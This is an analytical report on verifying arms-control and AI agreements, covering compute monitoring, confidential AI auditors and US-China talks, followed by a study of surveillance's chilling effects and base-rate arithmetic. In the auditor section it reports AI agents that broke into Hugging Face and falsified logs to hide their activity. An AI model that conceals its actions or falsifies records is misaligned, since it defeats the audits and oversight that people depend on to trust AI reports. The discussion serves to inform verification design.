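In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. The model therefore gives designers a good reason to work on inspections that reveal less. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

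### What earlier inspectors saw

Iraq is their clearest example of a state for which openness was too dangerous. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to question its staff and search his palaces at a time when the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

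Coe and Vaynman think that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is a lot to infer from one motive, since the United States had other reasons to want Saddam gone. But the evidence that Iraq feared the inspectors is strong, and includes recordings of Saddam's meetings with senior officials.

Some agreements have avoided the problem by doing without inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so only close inspection would have shown convincingly that countries were complying, and Britain feared that inspection would reveal how few supplies its forces had. Satellites later allowed the United States and the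 Soviet Union to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspecting each other's bases.

Mobile missiles were harder to count from space. In the early 1980s, during talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

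Inspections under that treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The sensor had solved the problem of secrecy at one factory, but by 2014 there were no inspectors to settle the dispute. The five-year delay between accusation and withdrawal is the kind of slow response that NIPP complains about.

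The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual overflights as a form of spying. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 made overflights more acceptable by limiting the number of flights and the sharpness of the photographs. The host country could examine the aircraft and its cameras beforehand, and all members could get copies of the pictures. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler treats such flights as an early form of structured transparency. But Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

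Nuclear safeguards have lasted longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what countries declare with what its inspectors measure, and uses seals and cameras between visits. Its greatest failure was in Iraq, which hid much of its nuclear weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors checked the material it had declared. Member states later let the agency seek access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that agreed to this.

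The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but much less access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that inspections of the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites that inspectors had been visiting, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The bombing gives other governments a reason to worry about who might see an inspector's notes, although it doesn't prove that inspections helped the attackers, because the locations of those sites were already public.

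### A warhead test that shows only a match

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge test to confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is real. Inspectors cannot simply X-ray it, because the image would reveal the design. The test uses neutrons and works like this:

1. The host country works out how many neutrons will pass through a genuine warhead at each point. Suppose it is 300 at one point and 700 at another.
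2. The host secretly loads the detectors with the missing numbers, 700 and 300, so that a genuine warhead will bring every total to 1,000.
3. The inspector shines neutrons through the warhead and reads the totals. If they are all about 1,000, the warhead matches, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.
4. A fake that lets through 500 neutrons at the first point would give 1,200 there and expose the cheating.

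The host might load one set of detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector also tests a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and chooses at random which set of detectors to use on each. A cheating host has at best a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds.

The 2014 work was a computer simulation, and researchers later demonstrated the principle in a laboratory with metal cubes. No treaty has used the test. It requires one warhead that the inspectors already trust, and it cannot find warheads the host has hidden elsewhere.

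### What an AI agreement would need to verify

Inspectors testing a warhead have to answer one yes-or-no question about one object. AI systems are harder to check because the same data centre can train a chatbot and then a cyberweapon. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because verifiers would need access to a great deal of information, much of it sensitive. It argues that limits on developing superintelligence are more promising.

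Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. One such rule might require developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before they release it widely. A verifier would have to establish that:

- declared models and outputs were produced in the way the developer claims;
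- the models, data and code have the required properties;
- no undeclared work took place in known data centres;
- nobody has hidden a large data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

A cheater will choose whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so Baker and colleagues want several independent sources of evidence for each. They suggest security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Combining weak methods can work, since two independent methods that each catch 12 per cent of violations would together catch about 23 per cent, enough to pass the threshold in the first example.

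Many of these methods do not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties were the least developed. The proposals for AI stood roughly as follows in late 2026:

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers' own reports of the computing power they use | In use, but without independent technical checks |
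| Satellite searches for large data centres | In use |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Feasible now, effectiveness unknown |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Works in cooperative tests, unproven against evasion |
| Repeating part of a training run to check a declaration | Research, with unsolved technical problems |
| Taps that fingerprint a data centre's traffic | Detailed design |
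| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | No working prototype |
| Confidential AI auditors | Sketch |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI |

Even perfect verification would show only that developers had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues leave open which rules would make AI safe, and they warn that badly designed verification could leak secrets and concentrate power.

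### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that hidden data centres are the weakest point in monitoring. They measure a data centre's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous on a building of its size. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite pictures but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the sort of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

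These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would find it difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but that inspectors could not rule it out. Sales and ownership records set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI, a research group, has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

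How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Four of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip performs a plausible 400 trillion calculations per second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in about three days but take about eight years to reach the highest. With 100,000 chips, it could reach the highest in under ten months. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power, which will tend to lower the necessary limit.

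New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, three makers of high-speed memory and one Dutch supplier of lithography machines. If these companies cooperated, inspectors could track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors searching for hidden sites would then mainly be looking for chips made before the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten's study considers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites than public research suggests.

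### Checking known data centres without reading everything

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to check what a known data centre is doing without giving a rival its models or its customers' data. It would work in four stages:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device, which evens out the timing and rewrites parts of the message headers where the operator could hide information.
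2. The device calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and sends only hashes to the verifier.
3. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. The operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and check that the results match, without showing the data to the verifier.

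Random checks could be very effective. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, checking 3,200 of them would find at least one false record 96 per cent of the time. Only 224 checks would be needed to reach the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. These figures assume that a check always detects a false record. That is difficult to achieve because repeating an AI calculation does not always give exactly the same result.

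Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre, but would not prevent the work itself. Someone would also have to guard the building so that no cable bypassed the device and nobody carried out a disk.

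A meter inside each chip could record the work more directly. Ansari describes a design that would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip, but cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Chips already have counters for many of their operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could probably tamper with them.

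Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reply that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This may be true, but inspections bring back Coe and Vaynman's objection, because inspectors inside a data centre see more than a hash reveals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who came to count chips might also learn about the building's security systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest sites. Governments could then find out what inspectors learn by accident before an important agreement depended on inspections.

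Some proposals would use hardware to support much broader promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a state could guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine another's nuclear deterrent. The idea is conjecture at present, but such a guarantee might remove a reason to attack first. Engineers would have to turn it into something a machine could check. This may be hard because research on tracking ships or analysing satellite pictures may be useful against submarines and missiles as well as for harmless purposes.

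### Confidential AI auditors

An AI auditor could handle questions too complicated for a meter or a hash. Two parties would jointly hire it and agree on a question for it to answer, such as whether a company had tested all its large models for help with biological weapons. The auditor would read the company's internal records and ask for anything important that seemed to be missing. It would then give both parties the same report and delete the records.

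A human auditor remembers what she has read and can take it to her next employer. A program running in a sealed computer could in principle erase everything except its report, so it could read far more without making the inspection too dangerous. This would be a kind of structured transparency in which the parties could write the agreed question in ordinary language.

Current models can review large collections of documents, but they would need to be much more reliable to audit a treaty. The other party would need proof that the right program had run and that nobody had copied the data. A company could plant misleading documents, and if every agreement used the same model, one trick might fool all the auditors. Rival governments might distrust an auditor built by either side's companies.

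The auditor would also depend on accurate records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An auditor who read only those logs could have reported the attack as harmless activity. Hashing each record outside the developer's control as it is made would prevent later changes, but it would not expose a record that was false from the start.

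A commercial contract would be a sensible place to try the idea, because a mistake there would cost money rather than upset the balance of power.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies could admit human evaluators sooner than they could build a trustworthy AI auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded third-party evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

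Evaluators who work inside a company could reveal much more than testing a finished product would, because they can ask staff about things the company has not published. How much more depends on whether they can examine models before release, speak to staff in private and report problems without the company's permission. They may also be cautious if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

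The pledges might reassure Anthropic and OpenAI about each other, especially if the same organisation worked in both and protected their secrets, but they would do less to reassure China. Coe and Vaynman note that a third-party monitor solves the problem of secrecy only if both sides trust it to report violations and keep out the other side's spies. China might not trust an American evaluator in an American company to do either, and a Chinese company would have similar trouble convincing the United States.

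On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no penalty for violations. Auditors may raise the chance of detecting a violation, but any loss to the violator would have to come from customers, investors or later government action.

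### Diplomacy in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but not to inspect each other's data centres. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements from September, in which the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would require its use, or what each side would have to disclose.

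In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods is easier than sharing results, because a government can explain how it looks for a dangerous capability without revealing which of its models has one.

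The experts VOA interviewed expected the channel to deal with specific emergencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A prompt warning could stop one government from mistaking such an accident for a deliberate attack, even if neither could fully check the other's account.

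Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other about them. Without domestic reporting, a government might learn about an incident in its own country from the foreign victim.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

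States may first try more demanding methods without any agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that the United States can use export controls to test checks that a later AI treaty could use. This would provide engineering experience, but China would first encounter the equipment as a way to enforce American restrictions against it. To accept the same equipment in a treaty, China would need to be able to inspect the design and apply equivalent checks to American data centres.

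## The case that surveillance harms a free society even when it is restrained

Some critics would object to a system for detecting planned attacks even if it worked exactly as its designers promised, so that nobody leaked data, no official looked up a former partner, and the software reported only real preparations for mass killing. They argue that people need privacy for close relationships and independent thought, that a power to interfere in people's lives makes them less free even if nobody uses it, and that societies correct bad laws partly because some people can break them unobserved. These arguments are separate, so a design that addresses one may not address the others.

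### Intimacy and independent thought

In a 1975 essay, the philosopher James Rachels argued that people need to control who knows what about them because they build different relationships by sharing different things. A woman might tell her doctor about a symptom, her sister about her marriage, and her employer about neither. If a stranger sat in on every conversation, she would find it hard to stay as close to her sister, even if the stranger never repeated a word.

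Automated screening can make people guarded in private conversation, even if software does not count as a stranger. A screening system might report what it finds to the police, so someone who knows about it has a reason to choose her words carefully even with her sister, in case a dark joke sounds like a plan. Spam filters have scanned email for decades and few people feel that anyone is listening, but those filters do not report what they find to the police.

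The argument about independent thought applies to reading as much as talking. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who considers "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read, think and communicate privately, essential to self-government. Citizens need to look into a question, and try out opinions they may later drop, before they defend a view in public. The Intercept (2016) quotes Penney as saying that if people are afraid to learn about matters like terrorism, this is "a real threat to proper democratic debate".

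Scholars give different explanations for the "chilling effect", the lawyers' term for the way surveillance makes people hold back from lawful acts. Frederick Schauer thought people mainly fear punishment and do not trust the courts to recognise their innocence. Daniel Solove compares surveillance to pollution. He thinks it changes the general atmosphere, because people worry about leaks, embarrassment, or a label such as "deviant" in a government file. A reliable promise to prosecute only mass killers would calm the fear of punishment but do much less about the worries Solove describes.

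The US Supreme Court was unsympathetic to such worries in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). It held that people could not sue over surveillance merely because they feared it, and it treated the costs of avoiding it as self-inflicted. Richards replied that plaintiffs cannot prove they were watched, because only the government knows whom it is watching.

### A power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* revived an old account of freedom. Pettit asks readers to imagine a slave whose kind master never gives her an order, so nobody interferes with anything she does. But she knows he could start giving orders tomorrow, so she watches his moods and tries to please him. Pettit concludes that she is unfree because her master dominates her, meaning that he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes.

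A government that holds everyone's messages and never misuses them is like the kind master. The objection still applies, because people depend on the government's goodwill.

Pettit's account does not condemn every police force and army, because he argues that a power does not dominate people if they control it themselves, through laws, elections and courts where they can challenge what it does. The account therefore allows some surveillance, but only if the people being watched have real control over it.

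Pettit's argument also distinguishes between designs that come with similar promises. In the search for the bank robber's phone, no single agency has the power to browse people's records, whereas in Drexler's threat-detection system, whoever controls the building does. Taking a power away answers Pettit better than promising not to use it, though the three agencies in the bank search still have some power if they act together.

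Defenders of surveillance can also use Pettit's argument. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, everybody else would be living at that person's mercy, which is also domination. Pettit wants states to protect people from private power as well as to limit their own, so he would have to count this in favour of surveillance, though it would not excuse a system that citizens could not control.

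### Room to break the law

In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Penney imagine AI that notices every rule violation, including littering and jaywalking, and fines people on the spot. They also describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man who was blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face, and a large electronic billboard displayed it with his name, ID number and a message that he was untrustworthy.

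Their main worry is what such enforcement would do to moral progress. They say that attitudes to same-sex relationships and marijuana changed in three stages:

1. Most people thought the behaviour was wrong, and it was illegal.
2. Many people came to accept it while it was still illegal.
3. The law changed.

The second stage depended on a counterculture of people who broke the law and whose lives showed others that morality could change. If AI had caught all of them at the first stage, others would have had no such example. Nobody can say in advance which of today's prohibitions later generations will regret, so lawmakers cannot solve the problem by exempting those prohibitions.

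Strict enforcement sometimes speeds up reform. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. This could well be true of marijuana laws, since millions of voters would have been fined or known someone who was. It is much less plausible for laws against gay sex in the 1950s, because strict enforcement would have fallen on a small minority whom most voters disliked.

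Openness also mattered, since many people changed their minds about homosexuality after a friend or relative came out to them. But gay people needed years of privacy before coming out was safe, and they could choose whom to tell.

The same lack of observation shelters people who beat their partners or cheat their employees. Schneier and Penney therefore have a strong case against enforcing every rule automatically, but not against enforcing any particular rule. Their argument is weakest against a system that looks only for mass killing, because society has nothing to learn from letting people try it.

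### What people read after the 2013 revelations

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about secret surveillance by the United States and its allies. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after they learned of it.

Penney examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together the articles received more than 81 million views. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

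Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 per cent. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual change, Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, and found an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent. Without the article on Hamas, whose traffic rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent. Monthly views of the other articles had been rising by about 41,000 each month before June 2013, and afterwards fell by about 26,000 each month.

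Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, so surveillance may explain only about 10 percentage points of the fall. Penney tried to isolate the effect by comparing the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles about security agencies. Traffic fell by 26 per cent for the terrorism articles and by about 19 per cent for the security articles, though the second fall was not statistically significant. Correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's changed the falls to 25 and 7 per cent. Traffic to the terrorism articles therefore fell by between 7 and 18 percentage points more, depending on the method. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, hardly changed.

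Fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people in April 2013, could explain some of the later decline. The data count page views rather than people, and they do not show which country the readers were in or whether they read the same material elsewhere.

The Hamas article also shows that strong interest can overcome a chilling effect. It had about 1.2 million views in July 2014, roughly 17 times its usual number, although this was 13 months after the revelations. Some of those readers may have been newcomers who knew or cared little about surveillance.

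Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked at 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. In the United States, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. In other countries, searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell. That fits Solove's explanation better than Schauer's, since the US government was very unlikely to prosecute foreigners for looking up an embarrassing illness.

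In a summary that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote that there had been many reasons to expect no change. Google's figures are totals, so a 5 per cent fall could mean that everyone became slightly more cautious or that one person in 20 stopped searching for these things completely. The second would be worse for democracy if those people belonged mostly to one religion or political movement. The data ended in December 2013, too early to show whether the effect lasted.

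### Surveys and null results

When researchers asked people directly, the answers varied. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22 per cent of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" because of the Snowden revelations. In a 2013 survey by PEN America, 28 per cent of the writers who responded said that fear of surveillance had made them curtail or avoid certain online activities.

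Muslim Americans had more reason than most to feel watched after 2001. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* mentions a 2007 survey in which 70.7 per cent of them believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1 per cent had not changed what they did online.

Neither kind of answer is very reliable. Penney notes that people tend to claim more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows, so the Pew and PEN figures may be too high. The figures from the survey of Muslim Americans could be too low, because people who believe the government is listening may not want to tell a stranger that they have started hiding things.

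Other measurements of web use after 2013 found only a small effect outside debates among journalists and academics. Penney also cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, in which participants did not behave more alike when they risked having embarrassing behaviour exposed online. The evidence supports a modest chilling effect on sensitive subjects after the revelations, but it is much weaker evidence that people became more timid in general.

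### Speaking out

Democracy depends on people saying unpopular things to each other, as well as on what they read in private. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism researcher, tested whether surveillance makes it harder to say such things. She began with the "spiral of silence". Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes this as the tendency of people to keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. Each person who keeps quiet makes the minority look even smaller, which silences more people.

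Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes an online survey that showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. The survey included a subtle reminder of government surveillance and asked how willing participants were to express their views. The effect of surveillance depended on what they thought of it. Participants who supported it were more willing to speak up when they believed they were in the majority, and less willing when they believed they were in the minority. Participants who merely tolerated it showed the same pattern more weakly. These two groups made up most of the sample.

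The abstract in Schneier on Security's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016) describes the people whose speech was chilled as those who accept surveillance as necessary. This counts against the hope of making surveillance benign by winning public consent, because consent did not protect people from the chilling effect and may even have been associated with a stronger one.

However, Stoycheff could not randomly assign people's opinions about surveillance. People who trust the authorities may also be more inclined to go along with the majority, whether or not anyone is watching. Her participants said what they would do about one invented post, and the groups were small because she divided 255 people by attitude and by whether they saw the reminder. The result justifies a larger test, but it is not enough evidence to show that consent makes the chilling effect worse.

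### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on the long-term effects of surveillance comes from East Germany, a dictatorship where, by the 1980s, about 1 per cent of people were secretly informing on friends, neighbours and colleagues for the Stasi. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how this affected people after the regime collapsed.

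Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district office of the Stasi had its own recruitment strategy, while the central government made nearly all other policy, so these neighbours could have very different numbers of informers and otherwise be much alike. A simple comparison of all counties would be misleading, since the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already different. To reduce bias further, the researchers used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. They also checked that informer density was unrelated to voting, unemployment and similar measures from the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed.

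They report the effect of having one standard deviation more informers per resident, an increase of slightly more than a third of the average density. This lowered people's trust in strangers slightly, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and cut the share who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also reduced income by 84 euros a month, about as much as 0.6 fewer years of schooling would, and increased the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had lived under the Stasi only as children. Lichter and colleagues' 2021 journal version also finds persistently lower trust.

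Political interest was lower immediately after reunification, and differences in income and unemployment appeared a few years later. This order fits the explanation that surveillance damaged people's engagement with others first and their prospects later. People could not read their Stasi files until 1992, so the harm is unlikely to have come only from reading them.

The result depends heavily on the method. In the raw data, counties with more informers had slightly higher trust, and the relationship turns negative only when researchers compare neighbouring counties across district borders. The analysis covered only 14 districts, so a few unusual Stasi offices could strongly influence the result.

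Lichter and colleagues found much the same effects after accounting for political arrests. This doesn't establish, as a critic of surveillance might argue, that watching does harm even without punishment. Everyone in East Germany lived under the threat of punishment, and the Stasi also wrecked careers and friendships in ways that never showed up in arrest records. The study compares more spying with less spying under a dictatorship, so it can't be used to determine what spying would do without one.

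The method of spying also matters. If your neighbour turns out to be an informer, you have reason to trust strangers less. Scanning messages with software doesn't require recruiting anyone's friends, but it can cover everybody. Marthews and Tucker (2017) point out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that the most thorough physical surveillance could keep files on only a little over a third of the people.

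### How much would apply to a narrow system

Most of these studies concern surveillance that was secret, broad or backed by harsh punishment. In 2013 people discovered that their governments had been secretly watching them, under rules they could not read. A narrow system with public rules would give people less to fear. Schneier and Penney list four things that make a chilling effect worse: surveillance itself, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. Public rules would reduce the uncertainty, and reports without names would make the system less personal, but an authority would still be watching.

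The people affected would also have to believe the promise, and that could be hard to achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading an article would benefit someone by 1 unit and ending up on a government list would harm her by 1,000. She will skip the article if she thinks the chance that reading it will put her on the list is greater than one in 1,000. During a war, the benefit might rise to 20, and she would then read it unless she thought the chance was greater than one in 50. This could explain why the Hamas article drew so many readers in 2014 even if people were still nervous. It also suggests that very slight distrust is enough to stop people from reading out of idle curiosity, which is how many first come to a subject.

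Even a narrow system that looked only for preparations for mass killing would have to monitor some of the subjects in Penney's study, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". If it made people reluctant to read about such weapons, the public would know less about the dangers the system was meant to prevent. Biologists, novelists and people who study terrorism would have the most reason to hold back, because their ordinary work most resembles preparation for an attack.

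What a system looks for can also be vaguely defined. The Homeland Security list put "radicalism" and "environmental terrorist" under terrorism, along with bombs, so a person with radical political views might wonder whether a system for detecting terrorists would count her as one. Designers could reduce this problem by limiting the system to physical preparations, such as obtaining a pathogen, and excluding opinions. The moral-progress argument would then be a weak objection to the system, unless a later government widened its scope.

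People confide in AI chatbot services that scan their conversations, which is some reason to expect surveillance to have a smaller chilling effect. But many users may not know about the scanning, and companies have less power over them than the police do.

None of the studies tested people who knew that an AI was reading their messages. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by giving volunteers the same chatbot for several months and randomly dividing them into three groups. They would tell the first group nothing about monitoring. They would truthfully tell the second that software reports only preparations for mass killing, and the third that staff may read anything. If the second group avoided politics, sex and religion no more than the first, that would be good evidence for the defenders of narrow surveillance. If it behaved like the third group, better technical safeguards would not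 solve the problem.

### Whether a catastrophe would do more harm to liberty

Defenders reply that critics compare surveillance with today's freedoms, when the alternative could be a catastrophe. Those killed would lose their privacy too, and frightened survivors might accept almost any measure. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and much of the surveillance that followed is still in place 25 years later. The reaction to an attack that killed millions would probably be far harsher, which is part of Bostrom's case for building a surveillance system in advance.

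This reply is strong because it does not ask anyone to value liberty less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that freedom is worth 1 per cent less in a society under surveillance, and that a catastrophe and the panic after it would destroy that freedom for a century. The surveillance system would then protect more freedom than it took away if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. If freedom were worth 10 per cent less, the system would have to lower the chance by more than one in 1,000. These are small reductions, and the calculation leaves out the lives the system would save.

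But the system has to achieve them, and it gets credit only for reducing the danger that would remain after vaccines, protective equipment and controls on materials. The harm is also very uncertain, because no study of page views can put a value on ideas that nobody explored or reforms that never happened. Adding up freedom across a whole society can hide who loses it. A 1 per cent loss might mean a trivial inconvenience for everyone, or that one person in a hundred can no longer live openly or speak freely. Pettit would add that people subject to a power they cannot control have lost something important, even if the total comes out in their favour.

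The defenders' reply also assumes that the system prevents the panic. If it missed an attack, or if a smaller attack fell outside its rules, people would be just as frightened as without it. Their government would already have the cameras, databases and software, and could widen the search within days. A country without them would have to build them first, which would give people time to calm down and object.

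## Whether surveillance would find the few people who matter

Surveillance can prevent a catastrophe only if it finds the people planning one, and the two sides disagree about whether it would. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could plausibly stop attacks with a considerable share of the weapons an individual might one day make, and he expects better technology to widen that protection. Sceptics reply that plotters are so rare that most of the people flagged by even a very accurate system would be innocent, and that the system would still miss some plotters.

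### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder, and a screening system flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. That would be remarkably accurate, but the system would still flag about 8 million innocent people along with 990 plotters, so only about one in 8,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter.

The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of the population that has the feature being searched for, before any test. If b is the base rate, d the share of plotters the system detects and f the share of innocent people it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

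db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Here b, the share of people who are plotters, is one in 8 million and f, the false-positive rate, is one in 1,000, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. Detecting every plotter would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. Halving the false-positive rate would double that share, but only to about one in 4,000.

A second, independent test of the same quality, applied to everyone the first one flagged, would leave about 980 plotters and 8,000 innocent people, so about one alarm in nine would be right. A third such test would leave about 970 plotters and eight innocent people. In theory, then, repeated testing solves the problem of false alarms.

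Bostrom imagines that if several great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A single test would not meet that standard, because it flags about 8,000 innocent people per plotter, but two independent tests would. A society can tolerate many more false alarms if an alarm leads only to a check of a laboratory's licence rather than to imprisonment.

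The burden also depends on how often the system screens people. If it screened everyone once a year and each alarm took an investigator a day to clear, it would need about 36,000 investigators, roughly as many people as the FBI employs. If it screened everyone daily with the same error rate, it would need about 13 million, and the average person would be flagged roughly once every three years. A published error rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is per person, per day or per message.

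### Missed cases and shared errors

Each extra test also misses some plotters. Ordinary policing can work despite missing some offenders. US police solve only around 60 per cent of murders, yet the risk of prison still deters many people, and one unsolved murder does not threaten the whole country. If a single plotter could kill billions, the ten people the first test missed might be too many. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 1,000, a system could miss no more than about one plotter in 9,500. That standard is stricter than necessary, since many plotters would fail even if the police did nothing, but it is far above 99 per cent.

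The designers could instead raise an alarm whenever either of two tests was positive. If the tests were independent, they would miss only one plotter in 10,000 but flag about 16 million innocent people.

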